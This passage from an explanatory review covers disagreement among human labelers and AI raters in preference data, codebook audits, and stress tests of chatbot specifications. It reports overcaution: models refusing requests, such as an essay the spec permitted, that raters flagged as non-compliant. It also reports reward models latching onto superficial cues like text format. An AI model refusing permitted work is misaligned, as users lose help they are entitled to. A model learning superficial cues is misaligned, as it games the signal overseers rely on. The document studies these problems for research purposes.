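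Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each answer. It learned from every label, including ties and the strength of each preference. It picked out the divided pair 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 58 percent on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer people preferred just as well. A version that predicted how many people would give each rating reached 65 percent on HelpSteer2. These results are better than chance, but a developer who relied on either model would still misjudge many pairs.

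Language models acting as judges were also too decisive. One named a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and 73 percent of those where they agreed. When people were split between an answer that complied and one that refused, it chose the compliant answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. It would have marked a model down for refusing such requests even if the developer had decided that the model should refuse them.

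The models in these experiments are now old, but researchers still use the data. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that people's ratings often form separate clusters or sit at opposite ends of the scale, rather than varying slightly around an average. It trained a reward model whose predicted scores are more likely to form separate peaks as people disagree more. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the share of labelers who prefer each answer, using MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other datasets. Developers can use such models to predict where people are likely to disagree. But two peaks could appear because people have different tastes or because they interpret the same rule differently.

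Developers have a practical reason to find the cause of a disagreement before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn superficial cues, such as text format. Describing the preference behind each pair in advance helped the team avoid such conflicts.

### The same pairs under different conditions

Dsouza and Kovatchev tried to separate the causes of disagreement by experiment. Their 33 students judged the same 720 pairs of answers both by rating each answer alone and by choosing between the two. If some items were simply hard to judge, the students should have disagreed about them both times.

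Dsouza and Kovatchev counted an item as ambiguous if two students' scores for it were at least 3 points apart. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two tasks was only 0.25, where 1 would mean that the same items were ambiguous in both. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that difficulty depends more on the task's design than on the items.

The numbers support a weaker conclusion. About 10 percent of ratings and 13 percent of choices were ambiguous, so we would expect an overlap of roughly 0.11 by chance. The items therefore mattered somewhat. The students also never repeated a task in the same format. If people change their minds as often as the participants who judged answers to their own questions did, many of the ambiguous items would have changed even in the same format.

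The two tasks also measure disagreement differently. Suppose one student gives answer A a 4 and answer B a 3, and another does the reverse. Their ratings differ by only one point on each answer, but they prefer opposite answers.

Dsouza and Kovatchev then replaced the students with language models and found even less overlap, below 0.07. This is weak evidence about today's model raters, because the largest model had 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the labels in this comparison came from how predictable each answer's text was to a model, not from a judgment of quality. Nakamura and colleagues found that newer models disagreed more on texts that divided people. They recommend leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because its disagreements may only show that it isn't good at the task.

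### A codebook audit, step by step

Tai and Li published a procedure for finding out why a language model's codes differ from those of human coders. It starts from an existing codebook and a set of reference labels, which are human codes that researchers treat as correct. The audit has five steps:

1. Screen the categories. Have the model code a development sample, and pick out the category with clearly the worst results and the one that the model most overuses or underuses.
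2. Locate the confusions. Make a table of which categories the model mixes up.
3. Find the cause. Read five affected documents for each major confusion, or up to ten if the cause is unclear.
4. Revise the codebook, but only where the codebook is at fault.
5. Test each version on held-out documents, which played no part in choosing or wording the changes.

The screening uses precision, recall and F1 for each category. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a category that match the reference labels. Recall is the share of the documents in that category that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both precision and recall are high.

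Step 3 takes the most judgment. The reader compares the document, the codebook, the reference label and the model's label, and chooses one of four causes:

| What the reader finds | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule clearly supports the reference label | Model error | Improve the model or its prompt |
| The rule clearly supports the model's label, or similar documents have different reference labels | Faulty reference label | Record the problem and leave the rule alone |
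| The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but the existing definition is enough to fix it | Codebook defect | Revise the rule if the same problem appears in most of the documents |
| The existing definition doesn't decide the case | Substantive choice | Ask experts on the subject to decide |

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also lists a simpler kind of error, in which a model returns a value outside the permitted range. Stricter output formatting can fix that.

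For step 5, Tai and Li estimate that a revision has to correct about eight documents before researchers can reliably detect the improvement, even if it causes no new errors. If a problem affects 8 percent of the documents in a category, researchers need to test about 100 documents from that category.

#### Political violence

One codebook sorts short news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 kinds of event. Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, did worst on the fallback category, "other", with an F1 of 0.404 on the development sample. It labeled 42 percent of these reports correctly and another 30 percent as assassinations.

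Tai and Li found two defects in the codebook. It defined "other" mostly as whatever fit nowhere else, which gave the model few positive criteria for choosing it. It also defined assassination as deliberate targeting, but its instructions were to use the label when a body has bullet wounds or other signs of violence.

The first revision limited "other" to reports that say too little about the attacker and target, and to events outside all the other categories, such as accidents with unexploded bombs. The next one required some sign that the killers had singled out the victim before a coder could call a death an assassination. These are the F1 scores on 1,045 held-out reports:

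| Category | Original codebook | "Other" revised | "Other" and assassination revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.429 | 0.487 | 0.535 |
| Assassination | 0.746 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| Riot | 0.725 | 0.773 | 0.771 |
| Average of all 12 categories | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.734 |

The total gain for "other" was 0.106, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.031 to 0.185. It had been 0.164 on the development sample, so testing only on the documents that inspired the changes would have overstated the gain. The model also recognized more riots, although nobody had edited that entry. The gain for assassination could be due to chance.

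The category for government attacks on civilians also had poor results, but Tai and Li didn't revise it because the reference labels were inconsistent. A report that police had destroyed four militant hideouts counted as an attack on civilians, while a report that helicopters had destroyed at least three counted as an attack on combatants. A new rule could have raised F1 only by teaching the model to copy the inconsistency. Recall for this category fell from 33 to 26 percent on the held-out reports even though it hadn't been revised, so a team should also check the categories it doesn't change.

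A second model can help find the cause. Llama wrongly put nine assassinations from the development sample under "other", and Google's Gemma 4 made the same mistake with eight of them. This suggests a problem in the codebook or the reference labels, though the models may have learned similar errors in training. The revisions raised Gemma's F1 for "other" too, from 0.456 to 0.509 on the held-out reports.

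Training a smaller model on the human labels didn't solve the same problem. That model did better than Llama overall on the development sample, but its F1 for "other" was 0.23, compared with 0.57 for Llama with the revised codebook.

#### Credit claiming

Outsiders had applied the credit-claiming codebook much less reliably than the original team had. When Llama applied it, the model used the fallback category, "descriptive", too often. Of the 70 statements it put there, 29 belonged in other categories. The main cause was the codebook's conflicting guidance on what Europe "must" or "should" do.

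Under the revised rule, such a statement counts as descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. On 321 held-out statements, Llama's F1 for credit sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653. Its average F1 over the four categories rose from 0.651 to 0.679, even though F1 for "descriptive" fell slightly.

Gemma had more trouble with statements that credit both the speaker's country and the EU. It often coded them as credit claiming. Tai and Li wrote a further rule that joint credit counts as credit sharing, and tried it on both models:

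| Model | F1 for credit sharing, before and after | Average F1, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.601 → 0.645 | 0.654 → 0.672 |
| Llama | 0.653 → 0.624 | 0.679 → 0.644 |

Llama didn't have Gemma's tendency, and it applied the new rule too broadly. Even Gemma's gain is uncertain, because on the development sample its F1 for credit sharing hardly changed and its average F1 fell.

Careful readers could also disagree about whether the codebook had a defect here. It didn't state who gets the credit when a speaker shares it, so the new rule looks more like a substantive choice than a correction. A higher F1 wouldn't settle the question, because F1 only measures how well a model reproduces the reference labels. Tai and Li suggest a stronger test in which people independently apply the old and new versions of the codebook.

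### Choosing a check and a repair

A developer can run this audit on preference labels if its labelers record problem codes and experts have decided the reference labels for a sample of pairs. If labelers record only a winner, the developer can still compare types of prompt but will find it harder to trace an error to a particular rule.

In the table below, "evidence" means researchers have observed the pattern in preference labels or tested the check on them. "Analogy" means the support comes from other kinds of text coding. Researchers have run almost no direct tests of the repairs on preference labels.

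| Pattern | Likely cause | Check | Repair | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers change their own answers | Slips, or little difference between the answers | Repeat some pairs after a few days and offer a tie option | Record ties and collect more labels for close pairs | Evidence: a small repeat test, plus a mathematical proof |
| Each answer fits a different reading of the prompt | Unclear prompt | Add the missing detail and have people label the pair again | Fix the prompt, or add a rule on when to ask the user for clarification | Evidence for the pattern, analogy for the check |
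| Labelers hold steady but disagree about length or format | Different tastes, or no rule on style | Give half of the labelers a rule on style | Adopt the rule, or keep both preferences | Evidence for the pattern, analogy for the check |
| Labelers hold steady and cite different rules | Specification gap | Tell half of the labelers which rule comes first | Add the ranking and relabel the affected pairs | Analogy |
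| Labelers confuse two problem codes | Unclear boundary | Make a confusion table, then read five to ten cases | Clarify the boundary and test it on new pairs | Analogy: the political-violence audit |
| Nearly identical pairs have opposite final labels | Faulty reference labels | Search for similar pairs | Correct the labels and leave the rule alone | Analogy: the political-violence audit |
| One labeler or model rater often differs from the rest | Misunderstanding, limited ability or a minority view | Compare with pairs that experts have settled, and ask for reasons | Retrain or replace the rater if it is wrong | Analogy |
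| Different items cause trouble in ratings and in choices | Task format, or ordinary inconsistency | Repeat each format as well as switching between them | Use the format that fits the training method | Evidence, but without a same-format repeat |
| A new rule helps one model rater and hurts another | The models read the rule differently | Test the rule on each model rater | Keep separate wording for each, or find wording that works for both | Analogy: the credit-claiming audit |

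## What disagreement reveals about unclear behavior targets

Tai and Li's audit needs reference labels, so somebody must first settle the right answer for a sample of items. Chatbot developers often have no such labels, only a list of principles and a very large number of answers that nobody has checked against it. Two projects from 2025 still looked for the unclear parts of such lists. One compared human labels with a set of principles, and the other searched for questions that make chatbots behave very differently from one another.

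### When principles agree, conflict or don't apply

A preference label records one overall judgment. Buyl and colleagues, who came up with the tired user's prompt, break that judgment into parts. They take each principle on a list and ask which of the two answers fits it better, or whether there is no difference. Every pair then falls into one of three cases:

| Case | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
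| Consensus | At least one principle favors an answer, and none favors the other | "911" against "You should call the emergency telephone number" |
| Conflict | Some principle favors each answer | "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, but "See a doctor" refers the user to an expert |
| Indifference | No principle favors either answer | Two equally harmless jokes |

When the principles agree on a label, the labeler has nothing left to decide, but when they conflict, the labeler has to choose which one to follow. If no principle applies, the label depends on something outside the list of principles, such as taste or chance.

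A developer can't easily get rid of these cases by editing the list. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs where none applies but probably creates more conflicts. Removing or narrowing controversial principles tends to do the opposite.

Buyl and colleagues call a label arbitrary if it goes against a consensus. A labeler's arbitrariness is the share of consensus pairs where this happens. For conflicts, they measure the supremacy of one principle over another, which is the share of conflicts between the two in which the labeler picks the answer that the first principle favors. Both measures leave out pairs where the labeler has no preference.

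Here is a small invented example with three principles and one labeler:

| Pair | Be helpful | Avoid harm | Refer to experts | Case | Labeler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | – | Consensus | A |
| 2 | A | – | – | Consensus | B |
| 3 | – | B | B | Consensus | B |
| 4 | B | – | B | Consensus | B |
| 5 | A | – | B | Conflict | B |
| 6 | A | B | B | Conflict | B |
| 7 | B | – | A | Conflict | B |
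| 8 | – | – | – | Indifference | A |

Four pairs had a consensus, and the labeler went against it on one of them, pair 2, so arbitrariness is 25 percent. "Refer to experts" and "be helpful" conflict on pairs 5, 6 and 7. The labeler sided with "refer to experts" on two of the three, so its supremacy over "be helpful" is 67 percent. "Avoid harm" has a supremacy of 100 percent over "be helpful", but that figure is based on a single conflict.

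Buyl and colleagues then turn the supremacies into a priority score for each principle, using the same sigmoid formula that links a reward model's scores to labelers' choices. If referral and helpfulness were the only principles, a supremacy of 67 percent for referral would put its score ahead by ln 2, or about 0.69 points.

Unlike agreement statistics, these measures work even when each pair has only one label. A developer could also use them to check whether labelers follow the priorities in its guidelines. If the guidelines rank safety above helpfulness but labelers choose the safer response in only 60 percent of the pairs where the two conflict, either the labelers aren't applying the ranking or the guidelines have exceptions that the measure doesn't account for.

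### Two safety datasets

Buyl and colleagues applied their measures to 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and 16,422 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, Peking University's safety dataset. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public how an AI should behave, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge every pair against each principle separately.

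The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. In Anthropic's data, no principle won every conflict, but labelers were most likely to side with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They were least likely to side with helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense because their task was to judge harm.

When the principles did agree, labelers often chose the other answer:

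| Who chose | Against a consensus, Anthropic data | Against a consensus, PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelers | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Two reward models trained on the dataset | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

"Arbitrary" is too strong a word for the human figures, because the labelers had never seen the 21 principles their choices were judged against.

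GPT-4o's near-perfect record also calls for caution, because GPT-4o determined the consensus. Its low figure mostly reflects agreement with its own judgments. The other figures partly measure how much a person or model differs from GPT-4o.

Some of GPT-4o's judgments look wrong. In one of the published examples, a user says that some people will always be rich and others poor. The first answer distinguishes unequal wealth from unequal opportunity, and the second asks whether the user thinks social classes are inevitable. GPT-4o judged that five principles favored the first answer, including human equality and support for marginalized groups. It judged that a principle against acting as if giving official professional advice favored the second, though neither answer gives such advice. Without that judgment, the pair would be a consensus instead of a conflict.

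With 21 principles, a few mistakes like this could change the totals considerably. A single mistaken judgment can also create a consensus if none of the other principles applies. The figure of 15 to 20 percent is therefore a rough estimate for this list and this judge, and it doesn't measure how often a developer's own guidelines conflict. To measure that, the developer would have to repeat the test with its own rules and have people check a sample of the model's judgments on each one.

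#### Whether chatbots inherit the labelers' priorities

Buyl and colleagues also compared how labelers and models rank the principles. They measured the share of principle pairs that labelers and a model ordered differently. Identical rankings would give 0 percent, and unrelated rankings would give about 50 percent. On Anthropic's data, the two reward models differed from the labelers on 14 and 21 percent of pairs. But the chatbots trained with those reward models differed on 44 and 71 percent, slightly more than before training.

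This suggests that a reward model can learn labelers' priorities without passing them on. The evidence is weak, though, because the chatbots were small and the test measured which of two answers they picked, not what they wrote. The Llama-based chatbot went against the consensus 67 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, so it may not have been able to do the comparison task.

### Questions that force a choice between values

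Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started from chatbots' behavior instead of labels. (Jifan Zhang led this work. A different Zhang led *Diverging Preferences*.) Their idea was that if a specification is unclear, models trained on it will get mixed signals and end up behaving differently. They searched for such cases in five steps:

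1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic researchers had found in Claude's conversations with users.
2. Have a language model write a question that sets the two values against each other, plus two versions in which the user leans heavily toward one of them.
3. Collect answers from 12 models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.
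4. Have Claude 4 Opus describe a range of possible answers for each value, from extremely opposed (0) to extremely favorable (6), and match each model's answer to a point on it.
5. Calculate the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value, and take the larger of the two as the disagreement score.

The questions are deliberately awkward. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Another is whether an internet company should charge low-income communities less. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit.

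Suppose five models answer the question about internet prices and get these scores:

| Value | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social equity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.83 |
| Business effectiveness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.49 |

The disagreement score is 1.83, and Zhang and colleagues count 1.5 or above as high. A score of at least 1.5 requires at least two models to be 3 or more points apart, for example if one is neutral and another takes an extreme position.

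They generated more than 410,000 questions and kept about 300,000 that were different enough from one another. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of these, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

### Do the models break their own rules?

Claude's and Grok's developers train them on different documents, so readers can learn little about any one document from disagreement between the two models. Zhang and colleagues therefore examined the five OpenAI models more closely, since these share a behavior specification called the Model Spec. Three model raters (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Model Spec and judged whether each answer complied with it. An answer was flagged if at least two raters called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

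Among the questions on which OpenAI's models disagreed, raters flagged all five answers as breaking the rules for 0.7 percent of questions in the lowest range of disagreement and 9.7 percent in the highest. Zhang and colleagues treat such cases as a likely sign of a faulty specification. If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, perhaps no answer could have followed the rules.

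A comparison of 1,000 questions from each of three groups gives a more complete picture. The last column divides the second column of figures by the first:

| Questions | At least one answer flagged | All five flagged | All five, as a share of questions with any flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% | 5% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% | 6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% | 6% |

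Total failures are nearly five times as common in the last row as in the first, but failures of any kind are also more than three times as common. When at least one model fails, the chance that all five fail is about the same in every group. The simplest explanation is that models both disagree more and make more mistakes on hard questions, whatever the specification says. Zhang and colleagues could reply that this chance should have fallen as disagreement rose, because a wider variety of answers should more often include an acceptable one. The pattern may also differ in the very highest range of disagreement, where total failures are nearly twice as common as in the last row.

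Even in that range, about 90 percent of the time at least one of the five models gave an answer that the raters accepted. The Model Spec seems to have allowed some answer to most of these questions, and the other models either missed it or found a different acceptable one.

### Three raters, one document

The raters' disagreements may be better evidence of unclear text than the chatbots' disagreements. The raters judged the same 5,000 answers using the same document, yet their Fleiss kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two raters, was only 0.42.

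| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 68% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% |

Claude flagged 48 percent of the answers, while o3 and Gemini each flagged about 36 percent. But Claude wasn't stricter on every answer. The figures imply that about 22 percent of all answers were flagged by Claude but passed by o3, and about 10 percent were flagged by o3 but passed by Claude. A developer that used only one of these models to produce training labels would also be adopting that model's interpretation of the specification.

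The choice also affects the main result. If a flag from any one rater is enough to count as a failure, all five OpenAI models fail on 49.4 percent of the questions with the most disagreement, instead of 9.7 percent. One of the raters, o3, was also one of the models being tested.

Zhang and colleagues read cases where the raters disagreed and found that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights. One user wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied one that contained nothing false. o3 found this acceptable, but Claude thought that leaving out two well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. The Model Spec was unclear about whether a deliberate omission counts as inaccurate, and human labelers could easily have split the same way.

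### Contradictions, vague wording and missing detail

A specification gap can take several forms, and each needs a different repair.

| Problem | What the text does | Typical pattern | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Two rules require incompatible answers | Models disagree, and every answer breaks some rule | Rank the rules or write an exception |
| Vague wording | A rule applies, but readers can interpret it differently | Raters disagree about the same answer | Define the term and add a borderline example |
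| Missing detail | The rules allow several quite different answers | Models disagree, but every answer passes | Add a rule, or leave the choice open on purpose |

Guidelines can contradict each other when a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Under the Model Spec, models had to "assume best intentions", which favors answering, and observe safety restrictions, which favor refusing. The raters could find fault with either choice. This example is also partly a case of missing detail, because the section on restricted content didn't list the risk in question. If the section had listed or clearly excluded that risk, the applicable rule would have been clear.

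A user asked for advice on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model's answer emphasized fairness and another's emphasized the market, and the raters flagged both for failing to "assume an objective point of view". That wording is vague when a user wants advice on a moral trade-off. An objective answer might set out both sides without a recommendation, or it might recommend something and explain why. The specification could settle this by giving an example of each and stating which is right.

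A guideline can lack the detail raters need to tell better answers from worse ones. In one example, a user in a dangerous situation asks how to build a weapon for self-defense. All five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, and some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The raters passed every answer, although some were clearly more useful.

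Missing detail may be harmless in guidelines that only separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. It matters more for preference labels, because a labeler comparing a bare refusal with one that includes safety advice has to choose between them.

### Is the specification at fault?

Some experimental evidence suggests that a specification's text can change a model's behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed. Unclear text could plausibly lead to inconsistent behavior too, although this experiment didn't test that.

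But models also differ for reasons unrelated to the text. In a summary of their work, Zhang and colleagues say they can't conclude that gaps in specifications are the only cause, and mention pretraining data and alignment methods as other causes. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) adds that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. Two models could disagree because each correctly follows a different version.

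OpenAI's tests show how much models can differ under a single document. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models with 596 prompts, each about one of 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, o3 80 percent and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent. Most of these prompts were simple, everyday requests, so contradictions are unlikely to explain the 17-point difference. Some of the difference comes from changes to the document since OpenAI trained the older models, but Guo and Wolfe think most of the improvement is real.

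*SpecEval* (2025) had found something similar in an audit of 16 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution, while GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on OpenAI's specification. Zhang and colleagues think many of the failures in that audit came from trade-offs between principles. That may be true, but showing it would require reading the failures rule by rule.

Models can also behave alike under very different documents. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a post by someone at OpenAI, describes trying the same prompts on ChatGPT and Claude. The answers were more similar than different, except that ChatGPT would roast a short, balding computer science professor, as the Model Spec allows. The comparison was informal, but it suggests that much of a chatbot's behavior comes from something other than its specification.

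#### Questions built to be hard

Zhang and colleagues chose questions that force a trade-off, so the share of questions that caused disagreement doesn't measure how often users run into a gap. They also took the values from Claude's conversations and used Claude to score the answers, and both choices could have affected which conflicts they found.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, and let them answer "equal" or "depends". Between 48 and 100 percent of each model's answers were neutral. A test that allowed only two options would have recorded all of those as preferences. This is a smaller problem for the stress test, where models wrote free answers and could score a neutral 3. But many users in that test demanded a one-sided answer with no caveats, which makes it harder for a model to stay neutral and still do what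 the user asked.

#### Errors that every model shares

One user asked for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. All the OpenAI models refused, so the disagreement score was low. The raters still flagged the refusals, because the Model Spec told models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion and said that no topic was off limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Model Spec also included an example in which the model helps with a tobacco company's business plan without moralizing.

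That example doesn't settle the matter, because a business plan can be accurate, while this essay would have to mislead. The Model Spec also asked for factual accuracy, so the models may all have resolved a real conflict in the same way. Either way, a search for disagreement would have missed the case because the models agreed.

Software developers face the same problem. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project in which models translated code. One faulty translation passed the project's checks, and the team found it only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, produced different output. If both models had made the same mistake, it would have stayed hidden. Because models share training data and tendencies, the paper treats disagreement as a good reason to investigate and agreement as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

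It makes sense to use disagreement among models to choose which cases people read first when reviewing a specification, but it can't give a count of defects. The summary of the stress test mentions "thousands of cases" of contradiction or ambiguity, but the paper gives only examples, with no count of the cases a person confirmed. A thousand questions could also expose the same unclear sentence. A developer should add a random sample of cases where the models agree, since only checking them against the specification can find errors the models share.

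### Later audits and revisions

Later work has mostly tested whether models follow their specifications. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and pressures models over several turns of conversation. Newer Claude models broke far fewer of the rules than older ones, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026). Some conflicts remained, such as when someone tells an AI to lie and it can't both obey and be honest.

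This improvement doesn't show that the text got clearer. Better training can make models follow an unclear document more consistently, just as a coding team can learn to agree on rules it never wrote down.

Each of Guo and Wolfe's test prompts comes with a short note on what would count as compliance in that case. They found that the notes made the grading model more accurate, though in theory it should need only the Model Spec. The Spec may be unclear in places, or the model may struggle to apply a long document. When a grade based on a note differed from a human label, they checked whether the note, the model or the human was wrong, much as in a codebook audit.

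OpenAI also looks for the kind of problem the stress test was meant to find. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives as one reason for revising the Model Spec ambiguities that lead reasonable readers to different behavior. It says authors should point out possible conflicts between rules where practical and explain how to resolve them. The Model Spec does this for honesty and warmth by saying that the model should be polite but shouldn't tell white lies.

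Several revisions deal with similar problems, though OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't link any of them to the stress test:

| Date | Change | Problem it could help with |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | A new top level of authority, called Root, above system-level instructions, which previously shared the top level | Contradictions between rules that used to have equal authority |
| September 2025 | A refusal style that aims to be more helpful near safety limits | Missing detail on what to offer besides a refusal |
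| August 2026 | Clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises | Vague wording about accuracy |
| August 2026 | A new section on being clear about capabilities and limits | Missing detail |

Zhang and colleagues' stress test used the April 2025 version, and the September changes came a month before they published their results, so some of their examples may already have been out of date. According to the release notes, some of the September clarifications came from public input.

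OpenAI could test a revision by having the same raters judge the same answers under the old and new texts. If agreement increased only for answers to questions with false premises, the new wording probably caused the increase. The test should include some human raters, because model raters could all misread the text in the same way.

However, more agreement isn't always the goal. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic generally favors cultivating good judgment over setting clear rules. Two models could both follow a document like that and still give different answers to the question about internet prices.

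## Which disagreements to settle and which to keep

Two labelers can prefer different answers to the question about internet prices without either being wrong. Whether the developer should merge their labels into one or keep both depends largely on whether it asked them to apply a rule or give an opinion.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the two approaches prescriptive and descriptive. In prescriptive labeling, people apply a standard someone else wrote. In descriptive labeling, people report their own judgment, and researchers expect them to differ. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

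To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions:

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
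| Control | The same question as the prescriptive group, but only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guidelines increased agreement, but asking about "criteria" and adding a short definition did not. The control and descriptive groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. People who were supposed to apply a standard seem to have used their own opinions instead. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) cites a similar result, in which reading Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved people's opinions partly toward it, but agreement was low (alpha of 0.29).

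Like the control group's instructions, many preference guidelines name a standard such as helpfulness and explain it in a sentence. Röttger and colleagues call the result an "undesirable middle ground", in which the labels neither reflect one standard consistently nor amount to a proper survey of opinion.

This was one experiment on one topic, so we can't infer from it how much detailed guidelines would raise agreement about helpfulness. It also shows only that people applied the guidelines in the same way, not that the guidelines were good.

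### What coders recognize and what they judge

Content analysts had drawn a related distinction long before. In 1999, Potter and Levine-Donnerstein sorted content by what coders need in order to recognize it. Kraus and Kroll apply their three types to AI labeling. The examples about chatbots here are new:

| Type of content | How coders recognize it | Example | Likely reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
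| Manifest | It is visible on the surface | Does the answer contain a table? | A slip |
| Latent pattern | They infer it from cues that a rule can describe | Does the answer avoid the question? | A missed cue or an unclear rule |
| Latent projective | They draw on their own experience and beliefs | Is the joke sexist? | Different experiences or values |

Kraus and Kroll would keep disagreement about both kinds of latent content, which seems too generous for patterns. Applying OVERCAUTION requires some inference, but its entry lists three conditions, and a labeler who overlooks the user's nightly drinking has made a mistake.

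They are more persuasive about projective content, where they warn against trying to define everything. They retell Potter and Levine-Donnerstein's story of researchers who classified violence on television and concentrated on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of amateur comedy clips, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

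A developer can still write rules for projective content. Hate speech is a good example of such content, and the prescriptive group reached a kappa of 0.78 on it. A developer can tell from the type of content how much of people's own judgment a rule will replace, but whether to replace it depends on what the labels are for.

### Six ways to settle a case

Adjudication is the procedure that turns conflicting labels into one final label. Teams can also settle a disagreement by changing the categories or the rules. Every method loses some information and gives some people more influence than others:

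| Method | Information it destroys | Whose view tends to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion to consensus | The original labels, unless the team saves them | Probably the most senior or confident person's |
| Third judge | The fact that two people saw the case differently | The judge's |
| Majority vote | The size of the minority and its reasons | The largest group's |
| Merging categories | The distinction, even where everyone agreed on it | That of people who thought it unimportant |
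| New rule | What later labelers would have chosen without it | The rule's author's |
| File of decided cases | Small differences between the old case and the new one | That of whoever decided the first cases |

#### Discussion and third judges

*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a study of how machine learning papers report their labeling, gives a sample description of the usual process. Labelers meet to discuss their disagreements, and if they can't reach a consensus, the project lead decides. Labelers who know this may concede before the lead gets involved.

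In *Organizing adult attachment in alternative ways*, seven coders of interviews about close relationships held weekly consensus meetings. The main developer of the coding scheme had trained them and compared their scores with his. Such a team's consensus will probably be close to the developer's view, which is fine if the aim is to apply his scheme.

Discussion does more harm when nobody saves the labels from before the meeting. *Human Shadows in Machine Minds* coded chatbots' responses to Rorschach inkblots by consensus and didn't formally assess agreement, so readers can't tell how much the coders disagreed before they talked.

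Having a third judge settle disagreements is quicker. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) compared an AI system with experts on questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Two people answered each question independently. If they disagreed, or if only one gave an answer, a senior blood specialist decided. The study dropped questions that neither person could answer and those on which the specialist also abstained. Dropping them makes sense for scoring, but it leaves the test with fewer of the unclear questions that doctors face.

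The team also sorted the disagreements into categories, including errors that wouldn't affect a clinical decision, different conclusions that would lead to different care, and ambiguous questions or records.

*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, also kept some disagreements. A senior researcher reviewed 57 test questions that had passed one check and failed another, removed 21 faulty ones, and kept the other 36, flagged as fitting more than one category.

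A specialist is well placed to settle a disagreement about a drug dose, but a third judge asked which of two poems is better only adds another reader's opinion. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, point out that the "expert" who settles disagreements is often one of the study's authors.

#### Majority vote

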